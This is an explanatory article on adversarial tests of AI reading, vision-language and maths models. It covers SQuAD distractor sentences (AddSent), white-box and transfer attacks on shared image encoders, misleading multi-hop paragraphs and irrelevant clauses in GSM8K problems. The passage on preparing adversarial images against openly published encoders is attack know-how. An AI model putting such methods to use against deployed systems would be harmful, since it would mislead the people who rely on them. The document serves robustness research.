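# Adversarial tests of reading and image understanding in AI models

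## How a test item can be altered without changing its right answer

An adversarial test of an AI model takes an ordinary test question and its passage or picture, and alters this material without changing the right answer. A person who reads or looks carefully should still give the same answer. If the model now gives a wrong answer, the altered input is an adversarial example. The change may be faint, such as a little noise added to a photograph, or easy to see, such as an extra sentence at the end of a paragraph. The tests described here are used to study how a model arrives at its answers to harmless questions. In related work, researchers also look for inputs that get a model past its safety training.

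Developers normally measure a model by its average score on a test set, a portion of the data that they keep out of training. Jia and Liang (2017) argue in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that a model can score well by picking up patterns that happen to hold for most test items, while ignoring deeper and more difficult phenomena. A high average therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on such patterns or can handle the more difficult phenomena.

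### Surface cues and shortcuts

Most photographs of cows also show grass. A program that has learned to name animals from such photographs can score well by detecting grass, but it will go wrong on a picture of a cow on a beach. Grass here is a surface cue, a feature that often accompanies the right answer but does not make it right. Relying on a surface cue is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gives the cow example, defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

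The usual test set does not expose the grass rule because developers split their data at random, so cows stand on grass about as often in the test pictures as in the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a small network must tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are also smaller. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. All three work equally well on new drawings with the same layout. To find out which rule the network has learned, testers need drawings that break the link between shape and the other cues, such as a star in a corner where only moons appeared before.

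In reading tests, the most common surface cue is shared wording. The sentence that shares the most words with the question usually contains the answer, and the answer to a question that begins with "when" is usually a date. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and every answer is a stretch of words from the accompanying paragraph. One of the questions is what causes precipitation to fall. The paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", so the answer is "gravity". Suppose a tester adds the sentence "Apple blossom falls under strong wind." This sentence is a distractor, meaning added material that is irrelevant to the question and leaves its right answer unchanged. A reader who has followed the paragraph still answers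 "gravity". A program that only searches for "falls under" and returns the next words now has two candidates and no good basis for choosing between them.

### Adversarial accuracy and the two conditions on an altered item

Jia and Liang put the comparison into two formulas. Let $f$ be the model, $D$ the test set, and $(p, q, a)$ a test item made up of a paragraph, a question and the right answer. Let $v$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that the model earns on one item. The standard accuracy is the average score:

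$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

An adversary $A$ is a procedure that takes an item and returns an altered one. The adversarial accuracy is the average score on what the procedure returns:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

For a test with pictures, the picture takes the place of the paragraph or joins it.

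The symbol $f$ also appears inside the brackets after $A$ because the procedure may query the model. For example, it can prepare five altered versions of an item, try them all, and keep the one on which the model does worst. This is a stricter test than average performance on altered items, because the model must answer every version correctly. A person or model that errs at random on one question in twenty, regardless of the alteration, would get all five versions right only about 77% of the time. Part of a drop from $\mathrm{Acc}$ to $\mathrm{Adv}$ can therefore come from the selection itself, so a fair comparison with people or other models tests them with a comparable procedure.

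Adversarial accuracy is meaningful only if each altered item meets two conditions. The item must be valid, meaning that a careful person would still judge the stated answer correct, and it must stay close to the original.

An added sentence can easily make a test item invalid. If the tester in the rain example had written "Drizzle falls under strong wind", "strong wind" could be defended as a second answer, because the same paragraph mentions that drizzle is a form of precipitation. A model that gave this answer would arguably have read the passage correctly, even though the added sentence looks as harmless as the one about blossom. Many such items would lower the scores of good and bad readers alike, so testers need to check that the items are fair before anyone draws conclusions from the errors.

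Closeness is a looser requirement, and Jia and Liang ask only that the new item be "somehow" close to the old one. Keeping the items close lets the tester attribute an error to the alteration. If the tester replaced the whole paragraph with a harder one, a lower score would show only that the new paragraph was harder. Adding one sentence and leaving the rest unchanged keeps the item close in an obvious sense. For images, closeness can be defined exactly. A perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values within a stated size limit, and a common limit allows no single value to change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. This keeps the altered image numerically similar to the original, but whether it looks the same to a person depends on how large $\varepsilon$ is.

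Geirhos and colleagues propose conditions for a broader class of tests, those whose items differ systematically from the training data. They too require a well-defined intended solution, which is close to requiring validity. Because time and resources are limited, they also recommend tests that most current models struggle with. This is sensible advice for finding weaknesses, but a low score on a test chosen because models struggle with it is poor evidence of how often a model would fail on everyday material. They cautiously suggest that if a prediction changes while the content stays the same, as with adversarial examples, something like shortcut learning may be occurring.

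### The F1 score

The score $v$ depends on the form of the answers. When the answer is a number or one of four options, $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is the share of right answers. SQuAD answers are stretches of text, and two people who agree on the answer often mark slightly different stretches. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". They therefore use the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the marked text.

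Take "monsoon trough" as the reference answer and the longer phrase as the model's. The calculation ignores punctuation, articles and word order. Dropping "the" leaves four words in the model's answer, of which two also occur in the reference. Precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, is 2/4. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the model has found, is 2/2. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

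$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

This answer would score zero under exact match, a stricter measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three reference answers for each test question. They scored each answer by its highest F1 against any of the references, then averaged over all questions. An average F1 of 70% does not mean that 70% of the answers were right, since some of the credit may come from partial overlap. An answer taken from a distractor usually scores zero because it shares no words with the reference, as with "strong wind" and "gravity".

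### Oversensitivity and overstability

Faint noise on a photograph and an added sentence in a paragraph both cause errors, but Jia and Liang observe that they exploit opposite weaknesses. The noise does not change the photograph's meaning, so a model that assigns the noisy version a different label is oversensitive. The added sentence exploits overstability, which is the failure to distinguish texts that differ in meaning. For example, an overstable model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent, although the different name and year mean that they report different events.

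Changes to text can expose both oversensitivity and overstability, and *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) gives an example of each. Replacing "1790s" with "nineties of the 18th century" keeps the meaning, but an oversensitive model may then answer wrongly. Replacing "America" with "Canada" can make a question unanswerable, but a model may still give the old answer, which is overstability (the paper calls it over-confidence). The paper attributes this second error to how models represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers. The vectors for "America" and "Canada" are very similar, so swapping the words barely changes the representation of the whole sentence.

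Swapping "America" for "Canada" in the question changes the right answer, so the new question can't be used with the old answer. A tester can instead leave the question alone and put the changed wording into an added sentence, called a distractor, which resembles a statement of the answer but is about something else. The right answer stays the same, but an overstable model mistakes the distractor for a statement of the answer and responds from it. Jia and Liang chose this method partly because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and software that rewords text with high precision was hard to build. Images do not pose the same difficulty, since very small changes to pixel values leave their content intact.

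Both weaknesses can come from relying on one feature, which Geirhos and colleagues say creates insensitivity towards others. A program that recognizes cows by the grass around them will fail on a cow on a beach, where only the background has changed. It may also report animals where there are none. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of an empty green hillside that a network might label as a herd of grazing sheep.

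### How a vision-language model handles a picture

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. A common task is visual question answering, in which the model answers a written question about an image. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the three usual parts that the image passes through: an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

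1. The image encoder divides the picture into square patches. In an example from Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, a patch measures 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 320 by 320 pixels would then yield 400 patches.
2. The encoder turns the colour values of each patch into a vector, and then adjusts each vector in the light of all the others, so that it reflects the wider scene as well as its own small square.
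3. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
4. The model converts the written question into vectors as well. In the design that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes, the image vectors and the question vectors form one sequence, with the image first.
5. The language model reads the sequence and writes the answer piece by piece, each time computing how probable every possible next word or part of a word is.

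Vo notes that many early systems for visual question answering used an encoder that picked out likely objects and made one vector for each, and that some models gave the language part access to the image vectors through separate layers. In all these designs, the language model receives only the encoder's vectors, not the pixels, so a perturbation of the image can mislead the model only by shifting those vectors. Misleading words painted on a sign in the picture also have to pass through the encoder, but a misleading sentence in the question does not. Because the language model can produce fluent text whatever the image vectors contain, a plausible answer does not by itself show that the picture contributed to it.

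### White-box and black-box access

The alterations a tester can make depend on how much the tester can find out about the model. In a white-box attack, the tester has access to the model's internal parameters, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate how to change each pixel to push the model towards an error. In a black-box attack, the tester can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines these terms slightly differently. It reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls the cases in between "gray-box".

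Testers can also compute an adversarial example on a model whose parameters they have, called the surrogate, and then try it on a model whose parameters they do not have. Success against the second model is called transfer, and it is more plausible when the two models share components. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) points out that many competitive vision-language models are published openly, including their image encoders, and that an attacker could prepare a picture on such a model and use it against any system with the same encoder. For instance, the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen's vision-language model have the same encoder.

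The kind of access a tester has to a model affects what an error is evidence of. A white-box search can try a vast number of changes, and NIST gives the study of worst cases as the main reason for running one. Success shows that a damaging input exists, but such inputs may be very rare in practice. Other alterations require no access to the model. For one version of their test, Jia and Liang wrote the sentences they added without consulting any model, assuming only that reading models are overstable. If a model fails on sentences like these, the failure cannot come from a search for its particular weak points.

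## Misleading sentences added to Wikipedia paragraphs

In 2017, the best program on SQuAD scored 84.7% F1, not far below the 91.2% that people reached. Jia and Liang doubted that such programs understood what they read, so they tested sixteen models published in 2016 and 2017 on paragraphs with one added sentence. They developed the test on four of these models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines several copies of a model. They then ran the finished test on the other twelve to check that it worked on models they had not used to design it. They drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set, a public portion of the data that developers use for testing.

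### How AddSent builds a distractor

According to one SQuAD paragraph, quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game, the BiDAF ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence is about a different game and gives a jersey number instead of an age.

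AddSent, the procedure that produces such sentences, has four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Software changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, taken from a database of English words, and replaces names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the procedure stops and returns the original item.
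2. The software picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fixed fake answer to each. For this question it is "Central Park", and for any person's name it is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
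4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions of the sentence. Three other crowdworkers then remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent tries every remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The first step should keep the item valid, since a statement about NBC's foreign business does not answer a question about ABC's domestic business. Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the end of the paragraph because a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

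They also built three variants. AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny searches for any ten words that mislead a particular model, whether or not they are grammatical. It starts with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tries twenty other common words and all the words of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected F1 score. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. The search can take thousands of queries per question, and it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. AddCommon runs the same search but tries only common words.

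### The scores of models and people

All sixteen models did much worse with the added sentences. The table gives average F1 scores. The two AddOneSent averages for models are calculated from Jia and Liang's scores for the individual models.

| Test items | Four main models | All sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
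| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not run | not run |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not run | not run |

To measure human performance, Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer each question and took the majority answer. People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but Jia and Liang point out that much of this loss comes from scoring each question by the worst result over up to five versions. If people were right 92.6% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get all five versions right only 68% of the time, even if the added sentences had no effect.

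AddOneSent avoids this problem because it uses one random sentence per question. It gives the fairest comparison in the study: people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost 28.8 on average. With the worst of several sentences instead of a random one, people lost another 9.7 points and the models another 10.2. These similar losses probably have different causes. People's attention varies between attempts, while a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can lose these extra points only because some wordings mislead it and others don't.

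People and models also made different kinds of errors. Jia and Liang looked at the questions that a model had first answered exactly right and then got wrong under AddSent. In 96.6% of these failures, the four main models took their answer from the added sentence. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors had nothing to do with the added sentence.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures on AddSent to check whether the items were valid. In one, the added sentence could count as an answer, because the software had replaced "Muslim" with the closely related "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." Since only about one item in a hundred was invalid, unfair questions can explain very little of the drop. The evidence that AddAny's items are valid is weaker. Jia and Liang found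 no contradictions in 100 failures on AddAny, but they did not test people on it, because running the search against human readers would have taken too many queries.

### Which sentences misled the models

The models' successes are consistent with word matching. The question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of cases where the BiDAF ensemble kept its right answer under AddSent, but in only 21.0% of cases where it failed. An exact match in the original paragraph apparently made the ensemble less likely to be misled by the near match in the added sentence.

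The ensemble was also harder to fool on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and one change may remove most of the distractor's resemblance to a short question, whereas a distractor based on a long question keeps many of the same words and still looks like an answer.

Shared wording can't be the whole explanation, however, because AddCommon lowered the four main models to 46.1 without deliberately using the question's words. AddAny and AddCommon both tailor their word sequences to one model, and the AddAny sequences transferred poorly to others. Those found against the single Match-LSTM model lowered its score to 7.6, but the single BiDAF model still scored 57.1 on them. AddSent sentences transferred much better. BiDAF scored 40.3 on those chosen against Match-LSTM,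 compared with 34.3 on those chosen against BiDAF itself. The very low AddAny scores therefore mostly reflect peculiarities of individual models, while AddSent and AddOneSent exposed a weakness that all sixteen models shared.

Training on SQuAD could easily have produced this weakness. Wang and Bansal (2018) point out in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that a model can pick the sentence most similar to the question and rarely be wrong on the training data, so training does little to teach it anything more demanding.

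### Training on altered paragraphs

An obvious remedy is to train models on distractors. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the training questions, skipping the expensive crowdworker step, and trained a BiDAF model on both the original and altered paragraphs. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to the 75.1 it scored on original paragraphs.

Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model's score fell to 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of a model that had never trained on distractors. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

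Wang and Bansal tested this explanation by varying the training data. Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserted the distractor at a random place in each paragraph and drew the fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the right type. Their model was a stronger version of BiDAF, which ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. Altered paragraphs made up 20% of its training data. The table shows its F1 scores after three kinds of training.

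| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Sentence at the start | Sentence at a random place | Sentence at the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the distractor mattered far more than the choice of fake answers. A model trained with distractors in varied places but with the old fake answers lost only about four points when tested with new ones. With varied training data, the large gap between the different versions of the test disappeared.

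All these tests still use sentences made the same way, by joining a reworded question to a false answer. The model may have learned to compare the names in a sentence with those in the question, as a careful reader does, or it may have learned to recognize the typical phrasing of sentences generated by rules. The scores don't show which. Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about which words are synonyms or opposites, which raised its AddSent score to 78.9. About a third of the remaining errors came from the distractor, and in some of those cases the distractor was malformed and actually answered the question.

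Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, increased the number of distractors instead of varying their position. He tested ELECTRA-Small, a small language model from 2020, using five misleading sentences that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for each SQuAD question. Without training on distractors, the model's score fell from 83.9 to about 29 when one of these sentences was added to the end of the paragraph. Training with one such sentence per paragraph raised the score to 84.2 on the same kind of item, but the model scored only 34.4 when the test paragraphs had two. Training with four or five generalized much better, with scores above 75 for zero to five sentences at the end and above 70 in most tests with sentences at the start.

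The exception was a single sentence added at the start, where the score stayed below 40. Marcus could not explain this result. This case most resembles Jia and Liang's moved sentence, and Wang and Bansal had already handled it by varying the position. One distractor in varied places therefore seems to be a better remedy than many distractors in one fixed place, although the two studies used different models and sentences.

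Marcus's items are also less reliable than the original ones. He discarded sentences that contained the right answer, but had no crowdworkers check the rest. One question was what committees in the Scottish Parliament are compared to other systems, and the right answer was "stronger". In the added sentence, they are like elephants in the African savannah compared to other systems. This is absurd but answers the question, so a reader told to rely on the passage could defend giving it as the answer. Marcus put 29 of the 100 errors he inspected in this class, where the added sentence kept some of the question's nouns. Part of the initial drop may therefore come from invalid items.

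Another way to get varied material is to have people write it. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo et al., 2020) had people write questions about a passage while a reading model tried to answer them, so that the writers could look for questions the model got wrong. This makes the question harder and leaves the passage unchanged. The writers can try many kinds of difficulty, whereas AddSent always uses the same one. However, the questions still depend on the weaknesses of the model the writers worked against, and how valid they are depends on how careful the writers were.

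### False paragraphs in questions with several steps

The 2017 models were trained on SQuAD itself, so they could pick up its surface cues directly. Large language models learn from a wide range of text and can answer SQuAD questions without being trained specifically on them, so they might be less prone to answering by matching words.

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested models on HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs and requires facts from two of them. They began with a 2019 test that adds paragraphs sharing many words with the question. This test had been very effective against models trained on HotpotQA, but it did not lower the scores of three large language models. Llama-2-70B's F1 score rose slightly, from 53.9 to 54.6. This suggests that shared words alone did not mislead these models,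 although the added paragraphs may have made little difference because HotpotQA already includes irrelevant ones.

Results from a test using single paragraphs suggest the opposite. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo on SQuAD items altered automatically with AddSentDiverse. With one worked example in the prompt, the model's F1 score was 80.3 on the original items and 58.4 on the altered ones. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether gpt-3.5-turbo was more susceptible or the SQuAD items were more misleading.

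Bhuiya and colleagues then designed distractors that imitate every step leading to the answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. A reader has to identify the game as Spy Hunter and then find the paragraph saying that Adam Dawes made the remake. The researchers split the question into these two steps, changed a detail such as the developer, and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs to fit. The first describes Road Blaster, a 1983 combat game by Atari, and the second says that Jonathan Fields made its 2003 remake. When given these paragraphs, GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields", although the question names Bally Midway as the developer.

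The false paragraphs replaced irrelevant ones, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same. On a sample of 250 questions, two false paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 7.2 points, from 87.1 to 79.9. Four lowered it by 14.1 points, from 91.1 to 77.0. GPT-3.5's score fell further, from 77.2 to 52.7, on a larger set of items.

Llama-2-70B lost 15.6 points when the false paragraphs formed a connected chain of facts and 12.8 when they came from unrelated chains. Two other open models showed the same pattern, but GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unconnected paragraphs. Some false paragraphs imitated only the second step of a question, which contains the final answer. The large language models tested this way found these easier than paragraphs covering both steps, while a smaller model trained on HotpotQA found them harder. This fits the view that the smaller model relied more on matching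 words and that the larger ones more often followed a chain of facts without checking every detail.

The evidence that these items are fair to people is weaker than Bhuiya and colleagues suggest. They read a sample of the items and threw out 13 that contained contradictions. They also gave 49 questions to five people with at least some college education, and concluded that the distractors "are not an issue for humans". But these people chose the right answer 70.6% of the time on average, even though they saw only the relevant lines and had just four or five options. Combining their votes raised the figure to 84.6%. Some of them described finding the right answer as "a bit tricky". They did not answer the same questions without the false lines, so we cannot tell how many of their errors the distractors caused. The study shows that false routes misled GPT-4, but it cannot show that people are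 much less affected, which Jia and Liang did show for AddOneSent.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published an AddSent score for a leading general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026. The most recent scores come from *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), a university course project that tested two small ELECTRA models. The larger model, with 110 million parameters, gave exactly the right answer on 68.9% of AddSent items and 85.5% of ordinary ones. After training that included AddSent items and extra training in telling similar names apart, it scored 89.9% on AddSent.

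The model may have improved partly because it saw some of the test paragraphs and their answers during training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's training mix included 10,570 ordinary questions, the same number as in SQuAD's development set, and AddSent takes its questions from that set. They also did not test the model on other kinds of altered items, so the result does not rule out the problem that Jia and Liang found when they moved the added sentence.

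The same concern would make it hard to interpret a high AddSent score from a current commercial model. SQuAD has been public since 2016, and Jia and Liang released their altered items and code in 2017, so both may well be in the text used to train large models. A model might have memorized the answers or learned what AddSent sentences look like. Such exposure doubled the retrained BiDAF model's AddSent score without making it much better at handling a moved sentence. Many SQuAD questions are also about well-known facts. A model that has learned who won Super Bowl XXXIII could answer "John Elway" without reading the paragraph. A low score would be easier to interpret, because prior exposure should make the test easier.

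In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) use invented facts to keep models from answering from memory. They take questions with two to four steps from the MuSiQue dataset and have a language model replace the answer at every step with a fictional one. The model rewrites the supporting paragraphs to match, then writes additional paragraphs that support false lines of reasoning, which diverge from the correct one at different steps. Without any paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, got none of the questions exactly right, so its right answers on the full test must have come from the text.

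With the original paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0 F1. Replacing the facts with fictional ones lowered this to 62.0, and adding the false routes lowered it by another 4.7 points, to 57.3. Most of the drop therefore came from the rewriting. The model may have done worse because it could not draw on what it already knew, or because the automatic rewriting made some passages unclear. In their main comparison, Yun and colleagues report a score of 53.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full test, not 57.3. If 53.9 is correct, the false routes lowered the score by about 8 points.

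Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 70.7 on MuSiQue and 49.0 on CRiT-QA. Yun and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the effect of the distractors on this model, so it is unclear how much of the nearly 22-point drop they caused. Every model they report on did worse on questions with more steps. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, scored 44.8 on two-step questions and 26.2 on four-step ones. Questions with more steps also have more false routes, and the scores do not separate the two effects. Stronger models have since appeared.

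The loss from distractors is therefore much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the 2017 models, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Robustness* that a small average loss can hide a larger number of changed answers, because irrelevant text may turn some wrong answers into right ones. Other recent studies look at long irrelevant documents and at reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

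Results on artificial distractors may also poorly predict how often models fail on ordinary text. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) argue that synthetic alterations poorly reflect how real texts change, so they instead replace SQuAD passages with revised versions from Wikipedia's edit history. These revisions are closer to what a deployed model will encounter, but the tester has less control over what changes than with AddSent, which only adds one sentence to the end of a passage.

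## Irrelevant sentences added to maths problems

The answer to a SQuAD question is a piece of text from the paragraph, and AddSent misled models by adding other text they could pick instead. A model has to calculate the answer to a school maths problem, which the text does not contain, and a distractor can lead it to use an irrelevant number. The models in these tests write out their steps, so a reader can often see where that number came in. The best-known tests start from GSM8K, a 2021 collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

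### One sentence about another person

One GSM8K problem asks for the bank balance of Lucy, who has $65, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The answer is $76. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a sentence saying that another person's monthly rent is $10. The model then calculated 65 + 15 − 4 − 10 and answered $66. The arithmetic is correct, but the model subtracted rent that Lucy does not pay.

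Shi and colleagues produced irrelevant sentences from templates and put one into each problem, just before the question. They started from 100 problems that could be solved with at least one prompting method, so they could trace new errors to the added sentence. The templates varied in whether the sentence was on the same topic as the problem, whether it used a name from the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's other numbers. This gave 58,052 altered problems, which they called GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context".

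The researchers tested two OpenAI models from 2022, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on a sample of 4,000 altered problems. When given a worked example and asked to write out its steps, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version for only 6 of the 100 original problems, but with about forty versions of each in the sample, even occasional random errors would make this number low.

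Added sentences misled the models most when they were on the same topic as the problem and included a familiar name and a number of similar size. The models therefore did not simply use every number in the text.

Telling code-davinci-002 that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Having the model solve each problem several times and taking the most common answer also helped.

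### A clause that sounds relevant

A careful reader can easily discard a distractor about someone else's rent. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used distractors about the things the question asks about. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. For one part of the test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but requires no operation.

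In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? Small kiwis still count, so the answer is

$$44 + 58 + (2 \times 44) = 190$$

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Meta's Llama3-8B both correctly worked out 88 kiwis for Sunday. Both then subtracted the five small ones without giving a reason and answered 185.

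All 25 models in the study, published in 2024 or earlier, did worse with the added clause. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-mini from 94.5% to 66.0%, and o1-preview, which scored highest on this test, from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. The drop of "up to 65%" given in the paper's abstract matches Phi-3-mini's loss in percentage points when measured from its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. Some weak models, such as Gemma-2b, which fell from 8.2% to 4.7%, lost few points because their scores were already low.

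Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether worked examples would help. In one version, the prompt contained eight solved variants of the same problem, without the extra clause. A model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers, yet several models hardly improved. Some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better, perhaps because they copied the steps more faithfully. In another version, the eight examples were other problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. This made no difference to Llama3-8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

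### Word matching or conversational relevance

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. They suggest that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them, and that wording similar to the added clause often called for subtraction. A model could then score well by turning each statement into the operation its wording suggests. This surface cue would fail when an added clause suggests an operation the problem doesn't need, just as grass fails as a cue for recognising a cow on a beach. The researchers report, for example, that models often treated a "discount" as a multiplication, whatever the context.

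But a person might also subtract the smaller kiwis. In ordinary conversation, mentioning a fact implies that it matters, and the philosopher Paul Grice made relevance one of his maxims of conversation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the models on these grounds, arguing that people would mention unusually small fruit only if they wanted it left out. If so, the model understood the clause but guessed wrongly what the questioner wanted. The written solution would look the same if the model had misunderstood the clause, so the kiwi problem alone is not enough to tell which happened.

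Other problems distinguish the two explanations better. In one, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at current prices, and the question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. A tendency to use every fact might explain this error but hardly excuses it, because the model answered a different question.

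Another item is harder to defend as valid. It asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The stated answer is $60, the difference in the purchase prices. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, so a reader could reasonably compare only the items that are left.

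#### The 2026 retest

The post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 retest that tried to separate clear items from doubtful ones. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the style of the published examples, which gave 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and actually relevant. It judged 117 of them, or 12%, truly irrelevant.

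The author tested Claude Haiku 4.5 from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, and the version of GPT-4o that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their paper. On the unsorted problems, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 clear ones, the models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result matters most for the original claim because this model lost 31.8 points in the original study. Its small loss on the clear problems suggests that doubtful clauses caused much of the original loss, and that progress since 2024 is not the main explanation for the difference.

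Some of the clauses were clearly right to discard. One said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which changes his total. Others seem fair to include, such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", since most careful readers would use the current price. The same sorting might have removed Liam's problem.

The selection may also be circular, because GPT-5.5 might be misled by the same clauses as the models under test. It would then label those clauses ambiguous and remove the items that cause errors. A second model, Opus, would have kept 36% of the clauses, and its choices agreed only modestly with GPT-5.5's, but the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. No people sorted the clauses. With 117 problems, each answer changes the score by almost a percentage point, so the test could easily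 miss a small loss.

The retest therefore weakens the claim that any irrelevant clause makes a model answer incorrectly. It does not show that the models read the ambiguous clauses as a careful person would. Stronger models than Opus 4.6 have appeared since.

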